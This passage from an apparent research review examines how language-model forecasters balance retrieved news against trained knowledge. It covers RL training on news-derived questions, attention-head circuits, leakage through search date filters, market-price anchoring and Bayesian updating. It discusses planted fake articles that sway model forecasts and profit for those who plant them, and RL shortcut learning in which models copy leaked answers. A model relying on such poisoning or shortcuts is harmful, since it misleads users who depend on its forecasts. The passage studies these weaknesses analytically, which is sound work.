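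Goyal's analysis has a consequence for forecasting that the team didn't test. Every question about an event after the knowledge cutoff is like the Emmy example. The subject doesn't point to a particular outcome, so $v_s$ is close to flat and only the context favors one answer over another. Tuning on such questions should increase reliance on the context and provide few examples like Einstein's, which later reduce that reliance.

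### Forecasters trained on real news

Developers have begun to tune models on questions about future events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForesight, a data set built from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote up to three questions about the event each article reported, with the answers copied word for word from the article. One example asks who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. A different model filtered the questions and rewrote those that gave the answer away, which left about 52,000.

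The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Each prompt contained a question and between zero and five passages that the system retrieved from a news archive, none dated later than a month before the question's resolution date. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, gave an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer was right. The reward was

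$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

After training, the model was competitive with much larger ones on questions from May to August 2025. Others have since used the recipe. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents by reinforcement learning, rebuilt OpenForesight-style questions from its own news archive for comparison.

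The reward shows what this training teaches about trust. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p\,[\,2-(1-q)^2\,] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p + 2pq - q^2$$

As with the Brier score, a model does best by stating the true probability, $q = p$, which here is how often answers of that kind have proved right in the archive. Suppose an answer that the retrieved passages clearly favor proves right 90% of the time. Training then moves the model toward 0.9 in such cases. Now suppose someone plants articles, and the favored answers prove right only 45% of the time. Stating 0.9 now earns 0.45 per question on average, while stating 0.45 would earn 0.65. But the model never met this situation in training, so it had no occasion to learn the lower number.

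Training on an archive without fabrications rewards the model for trusting whatever the archive holds, though this is inferred from the reward, not measured. A model that treated every announced merger as complete would still lose reward, because many deals in genuine news fall through. The model can therefore learn how often reported plans succeed, but it has no reason to learn how often reports are invented.

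Late reporting probably strengthens the habit. News stories sometimes cover events that happened weeks earlier, so a passage published a month before a question's official resolution date can already contain the outcome. Chandak and colleagues checked their test set for this with a stronger model and a search tool, and removed at least a fifth of the original 1,000 candidates. They skipped such checks for the training questions because of the cost, so in some training cases copying the answer from a passage earns the full reward. Reinforcement learning also seems able to teach a model this kind of shortcut. In an earlier version of the data, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their own text, and a model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. The team suggests that it may have learned to look for the answer in the question.

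The nearest experimental support comes from Kim and colleagues' synthetic biographies. A network pretrained on text with 1% errors learned to prefer its memory on facts it knew well. Brief further training on error-free text about only 1,000 people weakened that preference, while adding errors to the later training strengthened it. The researchers recommend adding such errors when developers expect to retrieve from unreliable sources like the open web. This is less promising for questions about the future, because random errors don't show a model which passages to doubt, and it has no stored answer to use instead. Invented articles with recognizable flaws might teach it more.

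To test the inference directly, researchers would need to train two copies of a forecaster, one on a clean archive and one on an archive with fabrications mixed in, and compare how much a planted article changes each copy's forecasts. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) provide only part of this comparison in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They found that an 8-billion-parameter forecaster from the company Eternis, trained on OpenForesight, usually followed a single invented article, but they don't report the same test on the model before that training.

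### A conflict inside the network

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, which represents what the model has computed so far. Within a layer, each attention head gives weights to the earlier tokens and brings over information from those with the highest weights, and a feed-forward block processes each token's numbers separately. After the final layer, the numbers at the last token determine the next word.

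Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training through these layers. A typical prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital of France. They used only countries whose capital the model named correctly without help. They ran most of the analysis on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. To measure what a part of the network contributes, they set its output to zero and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed.

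Switching off the feed-forward blocks in the early layers changed the answer's probability a great deal, while switching off the late ones had little or no effect. Jin and colleagues think the early blocks add meaning to each word, so that the numbers at "France" include facts about France. Attention then carries the question to the last token, first the relation ("capital") and then the subject ("France").

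The conflict arises in the second half of the network, where the last token can collect either the stored answer, Paris, from the word "France" or the alternative from the word "Rome" in the false sentence. When the model was going to answer from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" made it more confident in Paris, and blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less confident. Memory heads mostly bring the stored answer to the last token, context heads mostly bring the answer from the text, and the stronger signal determines the next word.

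To test this, the team switched off heads in eight models, the newest of them from the Llama 2 family. Before any change, the models gave the stored capital about half the time. Switching off the context heads raised that to 93.7%. Switching off the memory heads instead raised the rate at which they gave the false capital from 50.3% to 88.8%.

The same work helps explain why a supporting passage brings models back to their stored answers. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with the true capital and one with a false capital, it chose the true one 97.6% of the time. It now copied the answer from the supporting sentence instead of collecting it from the country's name, and something in the attention layers evidently favored the copy that matched the model's stored answer.

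Li, Chen and Tong (2025), as summarized by Fouilhé and colleagues, found that a head can switch from promoting memory to promoting context when the conflict changes slightly, and that the effect of switching off several heads together is not the sum of their separate effects. "Memory head" is therefore better understood as a description of what a head mostly does on a particular kind of prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues also measured the probabilities the network would give the answers from memory and from context if it stopped at each layer. In all four model families they tested, including recent ones, the gap between the two answers opened decisively only in the second half of the network, as it had in GPT-2 XL.

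Whether a model gives the memorized answer or the one in its context depends heavily on details unrelated to either answer. Rewording the question could change how often a model gave the memorized answer by as much as 95 percentage points. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate at which a mid-sized Pythia followed the sentence from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by 28 to 39 points in some Qwen3 and Ministral models. A coherent passage elaborating on the false claim had a more consistent effect, raising the probability of the false answer in all 31 models. Of these conditions, retrieved news most resembles the elaborated passage, because it is usually coherent and detailed.

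The network can also rely too much on memory. *ReDeEP* (2025), by Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues, traces some invented answers to copying heads that fail to retain what they attended to in the text, and to feed-forward layers that add too much stored knowledge. *Three Regimes* cites this work to explain why passages suppress memory, but both faults weaken the passage's influence, so they fit the opposite error better. They are also in some tension with Jin's finding that late feed-forward blocks hardly matter, though the models and tasks differ, and naming a capital in one word is much simpler than writing a paragraph based on a document.

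*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) found parts of a model that are crucial for judging whether a passage is relevant, and parts that copy from it. This may matter for forecasting because a planted article is written to be relevant, so it would pass a relevance check.

### With no stored value to recall

Jin and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer, so the context always competed with a stored answer. The model has no stored answer about the merger of companies A and B for memory heads to retrieve. The simplest extrapolation is that context heads then have no competition from memory heads.

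Some evidence from trivia suggests that models can follow the context because they have no memorized answer. Fouilhé and colleagues checked what each model could recall without a false sentence in front of the question. The smaller Pythia models and the GPT-2 family knew none of the book authors in the test set, which is the obvious reason they almost never gave the correct author when a false sentence named another. Nearly all but the smallest models knew capitals and official languages well, so on those questions the test measured real competition between memory and context. Studies that don't make this check can mistake ignorance for a preference for the context. Kim and colleagues' networks also followed the passage on rare people throughout training.

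Forecasts differ from these cases in two ways. First, the answer takes a different form. A head can copy "Rome" into an answer about a capital, but a forecast is a number such as 0.87, which appears nowhere in an article reporting that the regulator cleared the deal. Heads that copy names may well bring "cleared" to the last token, but the model must still compute, in later steps, how much the clearance raises the chance that the deal will close by 30 June. Experiments on copying single names don't show how it does this.

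The other difference is in what memory contributes. If the network never learned a person's birth city, it has 200 equally likely options, but it still has a prior estimate of whether a merger will happen. So $v_s$ in Goyal's equation may be flat only in the sense that the model recalls no outcome. General knowledge could still favor Yes or No, through the same heads that recall capitals or through others. The circuit studies measured neither possibility, since they all used facts with a single correct answer.

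### How much of a forecast comes before the reasoning

Most current forecasting models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in principle they could use it to weigh an article against general knowledge. Sarfati and colleagues, at the companies Goodfire and Eternis, tested how much the reasoning contributes in a larger forecaster from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They gave it the usual prompt, with the question, its background and the retrieved articles. For each question, they let the model reason freely in ten runs. In ten others, they inserted an empty reasoning section and the opening of the answer, so that the model had to answer immediately.

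The forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer 67% of the time on the main test set of 302 questions, and 64% and 56% of the time on two sets made from later Al Jazeera articles. Some of the mismatches may be due to chance. Across ten runs on each question, the 8-billion-parameter forecaster gave its most common answer in at most 66% of runs, even at the least random setting.

Reasoning had even less effect on how the model ranked questions by its stated confidence. On the main set, confidence with and without reasoning, averaged over the runs for each question, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, and it made the model more certain of its leading answer on two-thirds of the questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of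 the time, usually because the right answer wasn't among the candidates the model was considering.

So this model has formed much of its forecast by the time it finishes reading. The articles may not have produced that forecast, because the prompt also contained the question, and the forced answer could reflect what the model would have said from the question alone. The questions were also open-ended, with names or places as answers, so the 67% doesn't directly describe a probability on a yes-or-no question like the merger.

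Other tests on the 8-billion-parameter model show that the articles affect its forecasts. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved passages mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Part of that gap must come from the questions, since outcomes that newspapers mention a month ahead are often easy to predict. The researchers also removed one article at a time from 354 prompts. In 460 of 1,303 removals (35%), the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have between two runs on the same prompt.

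## What a model has in place of a stored answer about the future

In April, nobody has a stored answer about 30 June, but people often forecast mergers from other things they know. The common explanation overlooks such knowledge when it also claims that a model with no stored answer about a future event has nothing to weigh against the retrieved context. Four kinds of information bear on whether the merger of companies A and B will close.

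| Information | In the merger example | An informed person in April | A model without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Whether the deal closes by 30 June | Doesn't have it | Doesn't have it |
| Recent events | What the regulator has done since the autumn | Has it | Doesn't have it, because it falls after the knowledge cutoff |
| Base rates and trends | How often announced mergers close, how long reviews take | Has it | Has it |
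| An outside estimate | The price on a prediction market | Can look it up | Has it only if the system supplies it |

The article about the clearance concerns a recent event. Suppose someone invented it, and the regulator had in fact opened a longer review in March. An analyst who followed the deal would know that the article was wrong without knowing anything about 30 June. A model with training data through March might recall the longer review too. The model in the example has a cutoff in the previous autumn, so it has nothing to compare the article with. It would have the same problem with a question about the past, such as whether the regulator cleared the deal last week. The knowledge cutoff therefore prevents the model from checking the article, and it matters much less that the merger question is about the future.

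Zhang and Stadie's invented articles for stock questions reported an event but gave no price or forecast, and their articles for prediction-market questions could not state how the question resolved. The model had to work out a probability from the reported event, so its general knowledge could still have limited an article's effect even if the model believed the article.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, traces one forecast in which general knowledge and a recent event supported different answers. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web and recorded a probability at every step, starting from 0.5. After one search it lowered the probability to 0.05, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then found that President Trump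 had signed an executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label, so it raised the probability to 0.65 and kept it there through seven steps of inconclusive searching. At the last step it submitted 0.28, on the grounds that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which take years to update, and the answer turned out to be No.

The executive order was real, but it moved the forecast too far. General knowledge about how such websites work brought it back down. The other four runs on the same question did not include the point about static maps, and the five runs averaged 0.57.

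### How good the prior estimate is

Lu and Zhang measured the prior estimates of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on their 500 resolved questions. Without news, the model scored 0.159 (lower is better), worse than the 0.127 for always giving the base rate of 15%. Market prices scored 0.074. When the model read the news, its score worsened to 0.250.

A standard identity helps show what went wrong:

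$$\text{Brier} = (\bar{p} - \bar{o})^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p - o)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average forecast, $\bar{o}$ is the share of questions that resolved Yes, and the last term is the variance of the individual errors. Qwen's average forecast was 0.33 without news and 0.49 with it, but only 15% of the events happened. The first term therefore rose from about 0.03 to 0.12, and this rise accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the deterioration. News hardly changed the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. When one question resolved Yes and another resolved No, the model gave the Yes question the higher probability about 71% of the time without news and 72% with it.

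So the news mostly pushed this model's forecasts toward Yes on every question. Its average forecast rose as it read more articles, possibly because journalists write more about things that are happening than about things that aren't. Adding a prompt that stressed base rates and a stricter relevance filter improved the score to 0.184, which was still worse than with no news. Hermes 3, a second small model, also did worse with news (0.226) than without it (0.192).

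Larger models make better prior estimates, though still not as good as a market's. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested four open models with up to 120 billion parameters on 4,974 resolved questions, giving them only the question, the date and the resolution criteria. Each question also had an outside forecast from a market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. The best model scored 0.0946, against 0.0757 for the outside forecasts after an adjustment based on earlier results. These scores aren't comparable with Lu and Zhang's because the questions differ. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's stated cutoff, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out some knowledge of the outcomes.

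A model's prior estimate also gets worse as time passes after its training cutoff. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested older models on questions generated from daily news. Without retrieval, GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% a year for events before its cutoff and by about 19% a year for events after it. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its cutoff than with no articles, but it did much better with articles from after its cutoff. This is what we would expect if the model mainly lacks information about recent events.

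### What searching adds

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, ran the comparison on stronger models. They took 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and had ten models forecast each one at five points between its opening and its close, with and without web search. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. The models did not see the market price. The measure was a skill score,

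$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{market}}}$$

which is positive when the model beats the price at that moment, zero when it ties, and −1 when its error is twice as large.

Search improved the overall skill of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point. Just after the markets opened, GPT-5.2 had a skill of +0.125 without search and +0.085 with it, so it beat the traders using only its prior estimate and did slightly worse after reading the news. Just before the markets closed, its skill was −0.96 with search and about −1.85 without. The model's parametric knowledge was the same at both points, but by the second the traders had learned about weeks or months of events that a model without search couldn't know about.

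Search helped all ten models on economic data and sports but hurt seven of the ten on politics. GPT-5.2 scored −0.005 on political questions without search, almost matching the market, and −0.484 with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that in some subjects the useful information is hard to find on the public web. They report no margins of error, and each subject had only 30 markets, so the result for any one model on any one subject could be chance.

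These results are more favorable to retrieval than Lu and Zhang's. *ForeDreamer* (2026) is also more favorable, reporting that retrieved evidence improved the average score of the models tested on Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark. Stronger models probably make better use of news, but some of the benefit may come from how researchers search.

### When the search returns the outcome

In a backtest, the outcome is already on the web, and the researcher has to keep it out of the context. Many researchers rely on a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. With Google's filter set to the date each question opened, they collected about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after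 that date, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

The dates on these pages are often misleading. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also let through a 2016 news article whose list of related stories included a launch in December 2023. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which gave away an answer.

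El Lahib and colleagues then had the open model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which the search had found at least one page containing the answer. The model scored 0.244 with no pages (lower is better), 0.242 with an average of about 74 pages that contained nothing from after the cutoff, and 0.108 with about five pages that leaked major information or the answer itself. So on these questions the apparent benefit of retrieval came entirely from leaks. The size of the effect won't carry over to other backtests, because the questions were chosen for having a leak and the same model rated the pages and made the forecasts.

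Some researchers avoid live search for this reason. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of the news, because publishers can update an article after its publication date and a search engine's ranking can reflect later events. Lu and Zhang dated each article by when a crawler collected it, because the dates printed on the pages ranged from 1995 to 2029. Later information is therefore unlikely to have affected their finding that news made small models worse. Murphy used a date filter, screened the results with a model, limited the dates in the data tools and blocked the sites that settle the questions. A second model still flagged later information in 1.5% of the results that got through.

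Lee and colleagues used web search with a date filter, which can let through pages updated after the cutoff, so *TimeSeek* probably overstates how much search helps. The overstatement may be modest, because pages leak less for recent questions. In El Lahib's audit, about 46% of pages leaked later information for questions from 2021, but 27% did for questions from 2025, because publishers had had less time to update them. The markets in *TimeSeek* were even more recent, closing between October 2025 and January 2026.

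### Starting from a market price

A system can also give the model an outside estimate, most often the current price on a prediction market. A price of 45 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens implies a probability of about 45%. Because traders follow the news, the price can reflect some of the recent events that the model has missed.

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on "mention markets", where a contract pays out if a company uses a given word on its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 forecast 856 of these contracts from information available a week before each call.

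| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.264 |
| News about the company | 0.237 |
| The transcript of the company's previous call | 0.204 |
| News and transcript | 0.199 |
| News, transcript and market price, with no instruction about the price | 0.167 |
| The same, with an instruction to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone, without a model | 0.140 |
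| 70% market price, 30% the model's revised price | 0.139 |

Given only the question, GPT-5.1 did worse than someone who always answers 0.5. So models don't have useful base rates for everything, and they evidently lack them for the words a particular company's executives use. The previous transcript made up for this better than the news did because it showed what those executives usually talk about.

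The price is context too, and a model that repeated it would have scored 0.140. GPT-5.1 did worse even when instructed to start from the price, so the other text pulled its forecast away from the price. On 70 contracts, its forecast was on the other side of 0.5 from the market's, and the price was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. The model did best against the market when traders were unsure. It was closer in 22 of the 38 disagreements where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of the other 32. The mixture in the last row beat the price by only 0.001, which could easily be chance.

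A model that is less accurate than the price can still improve on it, and Tiwari and colleagues work out when. Let $g$ be the outside forecast, $f$ the model's forecast and $y$ the outcome, 0 or 1. Moving the outside forecast part of the way toward the model's gives

$$h = g + \lambda (f - g)$$

The expected Brier score of $h$ is lowest at

$$\lambda^{*} = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(g-y)]}{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]}$$

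and the improvement over $g$ alone is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(g-y)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]}$$

The numerator measures whether the model tends to disagree with the market in the direction that corrects the market's errors. If the model's forecast tends to be above the price when the price is too low, and below it when the price is too high, then $\lambda^{*}$ is positive and the forecast is useful. If the model's disagreements are unrelated to the market's errors, the best weight is zero.

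In their data, the improvement was 0.00153 when the models forecast without the outside estimate and 0.00072 when they had it. A model given the price shifts its forecast toward that price, so the forecast adds less new information. The appropriate weight on the models' forecasts was about 0.20 for the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 for the quarter with the most.

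Murphy's results also suggest that the market price is hard to improve on. Murphy's system receives the price in its prompt and then searches. On 200 market questions, it had a score equivalent to about 0.026, against 0.034 for the price alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two rival systems that also received the price did slightly worse than the price alone.

A market price could in principle help a forecaster resist an invented article, since traders who knew the truth would not have moved the price in response to it. None of these experiments included both an invented article and a price, but one study added real news to prompts that already contained a price.

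### A model that may have known the outcomes

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of war news, is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether models lack a stored answer about the future. It used 111 markets about Ukraine from the prediction platform Polymarket, covering January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 were about whether one side would control a given town by a given date, and 46 were about diplomacy. For about eight dates per market, the researchers asked models to predict the market's price at several points over the following week, which produced about 93,000 predictions.

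The models made each prediction several times with different material in the context. The smallest prompt contained a description of the market and its current price. Others added a price chart or English-language news, and the fullest English version combined the chart, the news, a map of the front and comments from traders. Another version added Ukrainian military sources, such as reports from the General Staff and posts by military bloggers.

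According to Khandoga and colleagues, three of the four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini) had training data that ended before the events. They describe the fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a control that had learned the outcomes because its training data extended past the events. If a stored answer is what lets a model resist the news, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have resisted it.

On the territorial markets, the full English material raised the three other models' predictions of Russian capture from an average of 2.0 percentage points above the market price to 3.4 points above it. Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted the most. Ukrainian sources reduced the tilt toward Russian capture in all three models, though only slightly in Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the diplomatic markets, the English material did not make predictions worse.

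The table gives each model's average error on the territorial markets a week ahead, compared with predicting that the price will not change. A negative number means the model beat this baseline. The last column shows how often the model was right when the English material raised its prediction of capture.

| Model | Error without news | Error with the full English material | Upward moves that were right |
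|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3% | +1.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +12.9% | +19.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.5% | +15.5% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10.4% | −9.4% | 27.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong about as often as the others when the news pushed it toward capture. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the error rate comes from the news rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge. Taken at face value, this counts against the common explanation, because a model with knowledge of the outcome still followed misleading coverage.

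But the error rate is a poor measure of deference, because it covers only the cases in which the model moved upward and doesn't show how many there were or how far the model moved. If the news was equally misleading each time, a model that raised its prediction by ten points on a hundred occasions would have the same error rate as one that raised it by a single point on five occasions. Only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved Yes, so most prices had to fall toward zero eventually, and upward moves would usually be wrong whichever model made them. In the same data, ignoring every upward prediction was enough to make the three other models beat the baseline, as we would expect if the right direction was nearly always down.

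The overall errors, however, are what one would expect if knowing the outcomes gave Gemini 3.1 Pro some protection. The English material raised the other three models' error relative to the baseline by 6 to 12 points, but Gemini's by only one. With the news in its context, Gemini still beat the baseline comfortably.

However, Gemini 3.1 Pro probably did not know the outcomes. Khandoga and colleagues infer that it did because, without news, it had almost no tilt toward capture and beat the baseline by 10.4%. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* documentation gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, the month of the earliest of these markets. Murphy used the same model for questions from October and November 2025 because its cutoff came earlier. Declared cutoffs aren't exact, but a newer and better forecaster could have produced these results without knowing what happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat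 the baseline without news, and nobody suggests that it knew the outcomes. On another market, about whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before June, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 0.33, which is a better estimate than the other models' 0.91 to 0.95 but doesn't look like a remembered outcome.

Khandoga and colleagues compared the predictions with the market's price up to a week later rather than with the final outcome, because so few markets resolved Yes. Remembering that a town never fell is only a rough guide to the market's price a few days later, so even a model that remembered the war perfectly could often be wrong on this measure.

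A cleaner experiment would give the same articles to two versions of one model, one trained on data ending before the events and the other on data ending after them. Comparing how far each version's forecast moved would show how much a stored answer keeps a model from being swayed by the articles, whatever their quality.

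## How far a news report should move a forecast, and how far it does

A model moves its forecast too far after reading an article if a careful reader of the same article would have moved it less. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives a way to work out how far the careful reader would move.

### What a report is worth

Call the reported fact $F$. In the merger example, $F$ is that the regulator cleared the deal last week. Let $g$ be the chance that such a report would appear if $F$ were true, and $f$ the chance that it would appear if $F$ were false, through a mistake or a lie. Someone who reads the report should then believe $F$ with probability

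$$P(F \mid \text{report}) = \frac{P(F)\,g}{P(F)\,g + (1-P(F))\,f}$$

The forecasting question is whether the deal will close, which is one step beyond whether it is cleared. The forecast is the average of the probabilities that a cleared deal closes and that an uncleared deal closes, weighted by how likely each case now is.

Suppose the model has learned that reviews like this usually run past April, and so puts $P(F)$ at 0.02. Suppose 90% of real clearances reach the news ($g = 0.9$), a cleared deal closes by 30 June with probability 0.85, and an uncleared deal closes by then with probability 0.10. Before reading anything, the model should forecast 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.115.

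If false reports of a clearance are rare, with $f = 0.001$, the article makes the clearance 95% likely and the forecast should rise to 0.81. If $f = 0.02$, the clearance is only 48% likely and the forecast should rise to 0.46. An analyst might also notice that no other outlet has the story. If other outlets would report a real clearance 80% of the time and never report an invented one, the lack of other coverage is five times as likely when the story is false, and the forecast should drop again.

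| Chance of a report if there was no clearance | Forecast after the article | Forecast if no other outlet has the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

The absence of other reports is evidence only if the system has searched for them. A pipeline that places five passages in the context may have failed to retrieve the others.

The reader should multiply the odds of $F$ before the report by $g/f$. Here the odds start at 1 to 49, and the report multiplies them by 900 in the first row of the table and by 45 in the second. The value of $f$ matters most when the news is surprising. If the model had initially thought a clearance 30% likely, the article should take the forecast to 0.85 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, and the reader could almost ignore the chance of a lie.

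So when false reports are rare, a model is right to move from 0.115 to 0.81 on one article it can't check. The Brier score penalizes too much caution and too much trust equally, so a forecaster who answers 0.46 when false reports are rare loses about 0.12, the same as one who answers 0.81 when $f$ is 0.02. Using one value of $f$ for every question is a mistake, because $f$ should be higher where someone gains from a lie. Few people profit from a false report of yesterday's rainfall, but a trader who bought Yes contracts on the merger at 12 cents profits if a false report leads forecasting bots to push the price to 46.

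A model's knowledge of recent events affects its forecast through $P(F)$. The model with an autumn cutoff knows nothing that would push $P(F)$ close to zero, so its ignorance justifies some of its deference. That ignorance doesn't justify a low $f$, though, because the model can estimate $f$ without knowing about the event if it has some idea of who publishes such stories and why.

A second report should move the forecast only if it adds information beyond the first. With $f = 0.02$, two independent reports of the clearance should take the forecast to 0.83, while a report and its rewrite should leave it at 0.46. A source's reliability also limits how far its report should move a forecast. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model reads an unverifiable report of a draw from an urn and judges how reliable the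 reporter is. A reporter who is right with probability $q$ can multiply the odds by at most $\frac{q}{1-q}$. For a source that is right nine times in ten, the limit is nine, which would raise the merger forecast only to 0.22.

### Headlines and the human crowd

The most direct attempt to compare models' updates with people's is EvolveCast, introduced in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025). It contains 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. To build it, Yuan and colleagues found substantial comments under the questions, searched for news from the week before each comment, and kept the article closest in meaning to it. The model forecast once as of the question's opening date and again as of the article's date, with the article's title and headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the model's change with the change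 in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period. They tested six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of which had extra training in reasoning.

They conclude that the models often moved in the right direction but by much less than the human forecasters did. Their tables support this only weakly. The models' forecasts moved the same way as the crowd's (up, down or not at all) in 22% to 35% of cases, and picking one of the three labels at random would match a third of the time. When asked only which way the news should move the forecast, and not for a probability, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time.

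The evidence on the size of forecast changes is indirect. The study reports the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which works out to a typical gap of about 15 points. That doesn't show which of the two moved further, and Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that the main results never compare the sizes directly. The larger models did lean towards answering "still" when asked for a direction, which fits the conclusion.

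The design would also make even a perfect reader appear to update too little. The crowd's change covers everything forecasters learned between the question's opening and the article's date, while the model received a single headline. The models also gave their probabilities on a scale of 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a shift of two or three percentage points, yet any movement by the crowd counted as up or down. When Yuan and colleagues gave the models every headline from the period, agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion one, and both models' forecasts more often moved when the crowd's had not.

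Other studies also find models moving too little.

- *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested pretrained models and found that all of them updated less than Bayes' rule requires, though larger models came closer to it. The cause is unclear.
- In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models that read both news and market prices usually gave lower probabilities than the market on events that went on to happen. Llama 4 Scout stayed hesitant even when traders were nearly certain. Because the comparison covers only events that happened, any forecaster who hedges would look too cautious in it.
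- *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to agents in order, started several models from the poor initial forecasts of the weakest one. The stronger models stayed so close to those forecasts that they never caught up with a baseline of making no prediction at all.

### Articles that bear on the question

Models respond more strongly when the retrieved text contains something close to an answer. The 8-billion-parameter forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied, for example, was far more accurate when the passages mentioned the correct answer. They think the model picks the right candidate when the articles mention it, and otherwise falls back on parametric knowledge. A good forecaster should mostly do the same, since genuine articles published a month before an event often name the likely outcome.

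The same model was overconfident in its final answers. Those it gave a probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those it gave about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Below 0.5, its probabilities were nearly accurate. The articles may not be the only cause of the overconfidence, because the model might be overconfident without them too.

Sarfati and colleagues removed single articles from this model's prompts, which held fewer than four on average, so one article could be a large part of the evidence. Even so, the forecast stayed roughly the same in about two-thirds of cases, because the remaining articles or the model's general knowledge were enough to support it. Some of the larger moves are due to chance, because the model's answers vary from run to run and the researchers averaged only three runs of each prompt.

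Lu and Zhang found that the average forecast rose with the number of articles, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. The 0.20 is lower than the 0.33 that their main model gave when it never searched, so it apparently comes from questions for which the search found nothing relevant. Those questions are likely to be quieter and more likely to resolve No, so part of the rise would be reasonable. The rise from 0.33 to 0.49 across all their questions is a fairer comparison.

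Another test used the same questions but added five machine-written articles meant to give equal weight to both sides. Balanced evidence should not change the average forecast, but the average rose by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the system. The articles may not have been as balanced as intended. The example Lu and Zhang print, for a question about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent, describes subpoenas and a shortfall of nearly a billion dollars in Tether's reserves. A reader who believed that article should have raised the forecast.

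The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how the model reads the articles. Lu and Zhang had the model forecast from each article separately, and once from none, then took the median. Its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. This may be because a model reading several articles together counts them as separate evidence even when they repeat each other.

Their model was also badly wrong on some genuine stories, including a reported apology letter from President Zelenskyy to President Trump and a media deal between ESPN and the NFL. Lu and Zhang suggest that it "treats any on-topic evidence as strong evidence". The misleading English-language war news that Khandoga and colleagues studied was also genuine.

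### Rumours, recent headlines and mistaken names

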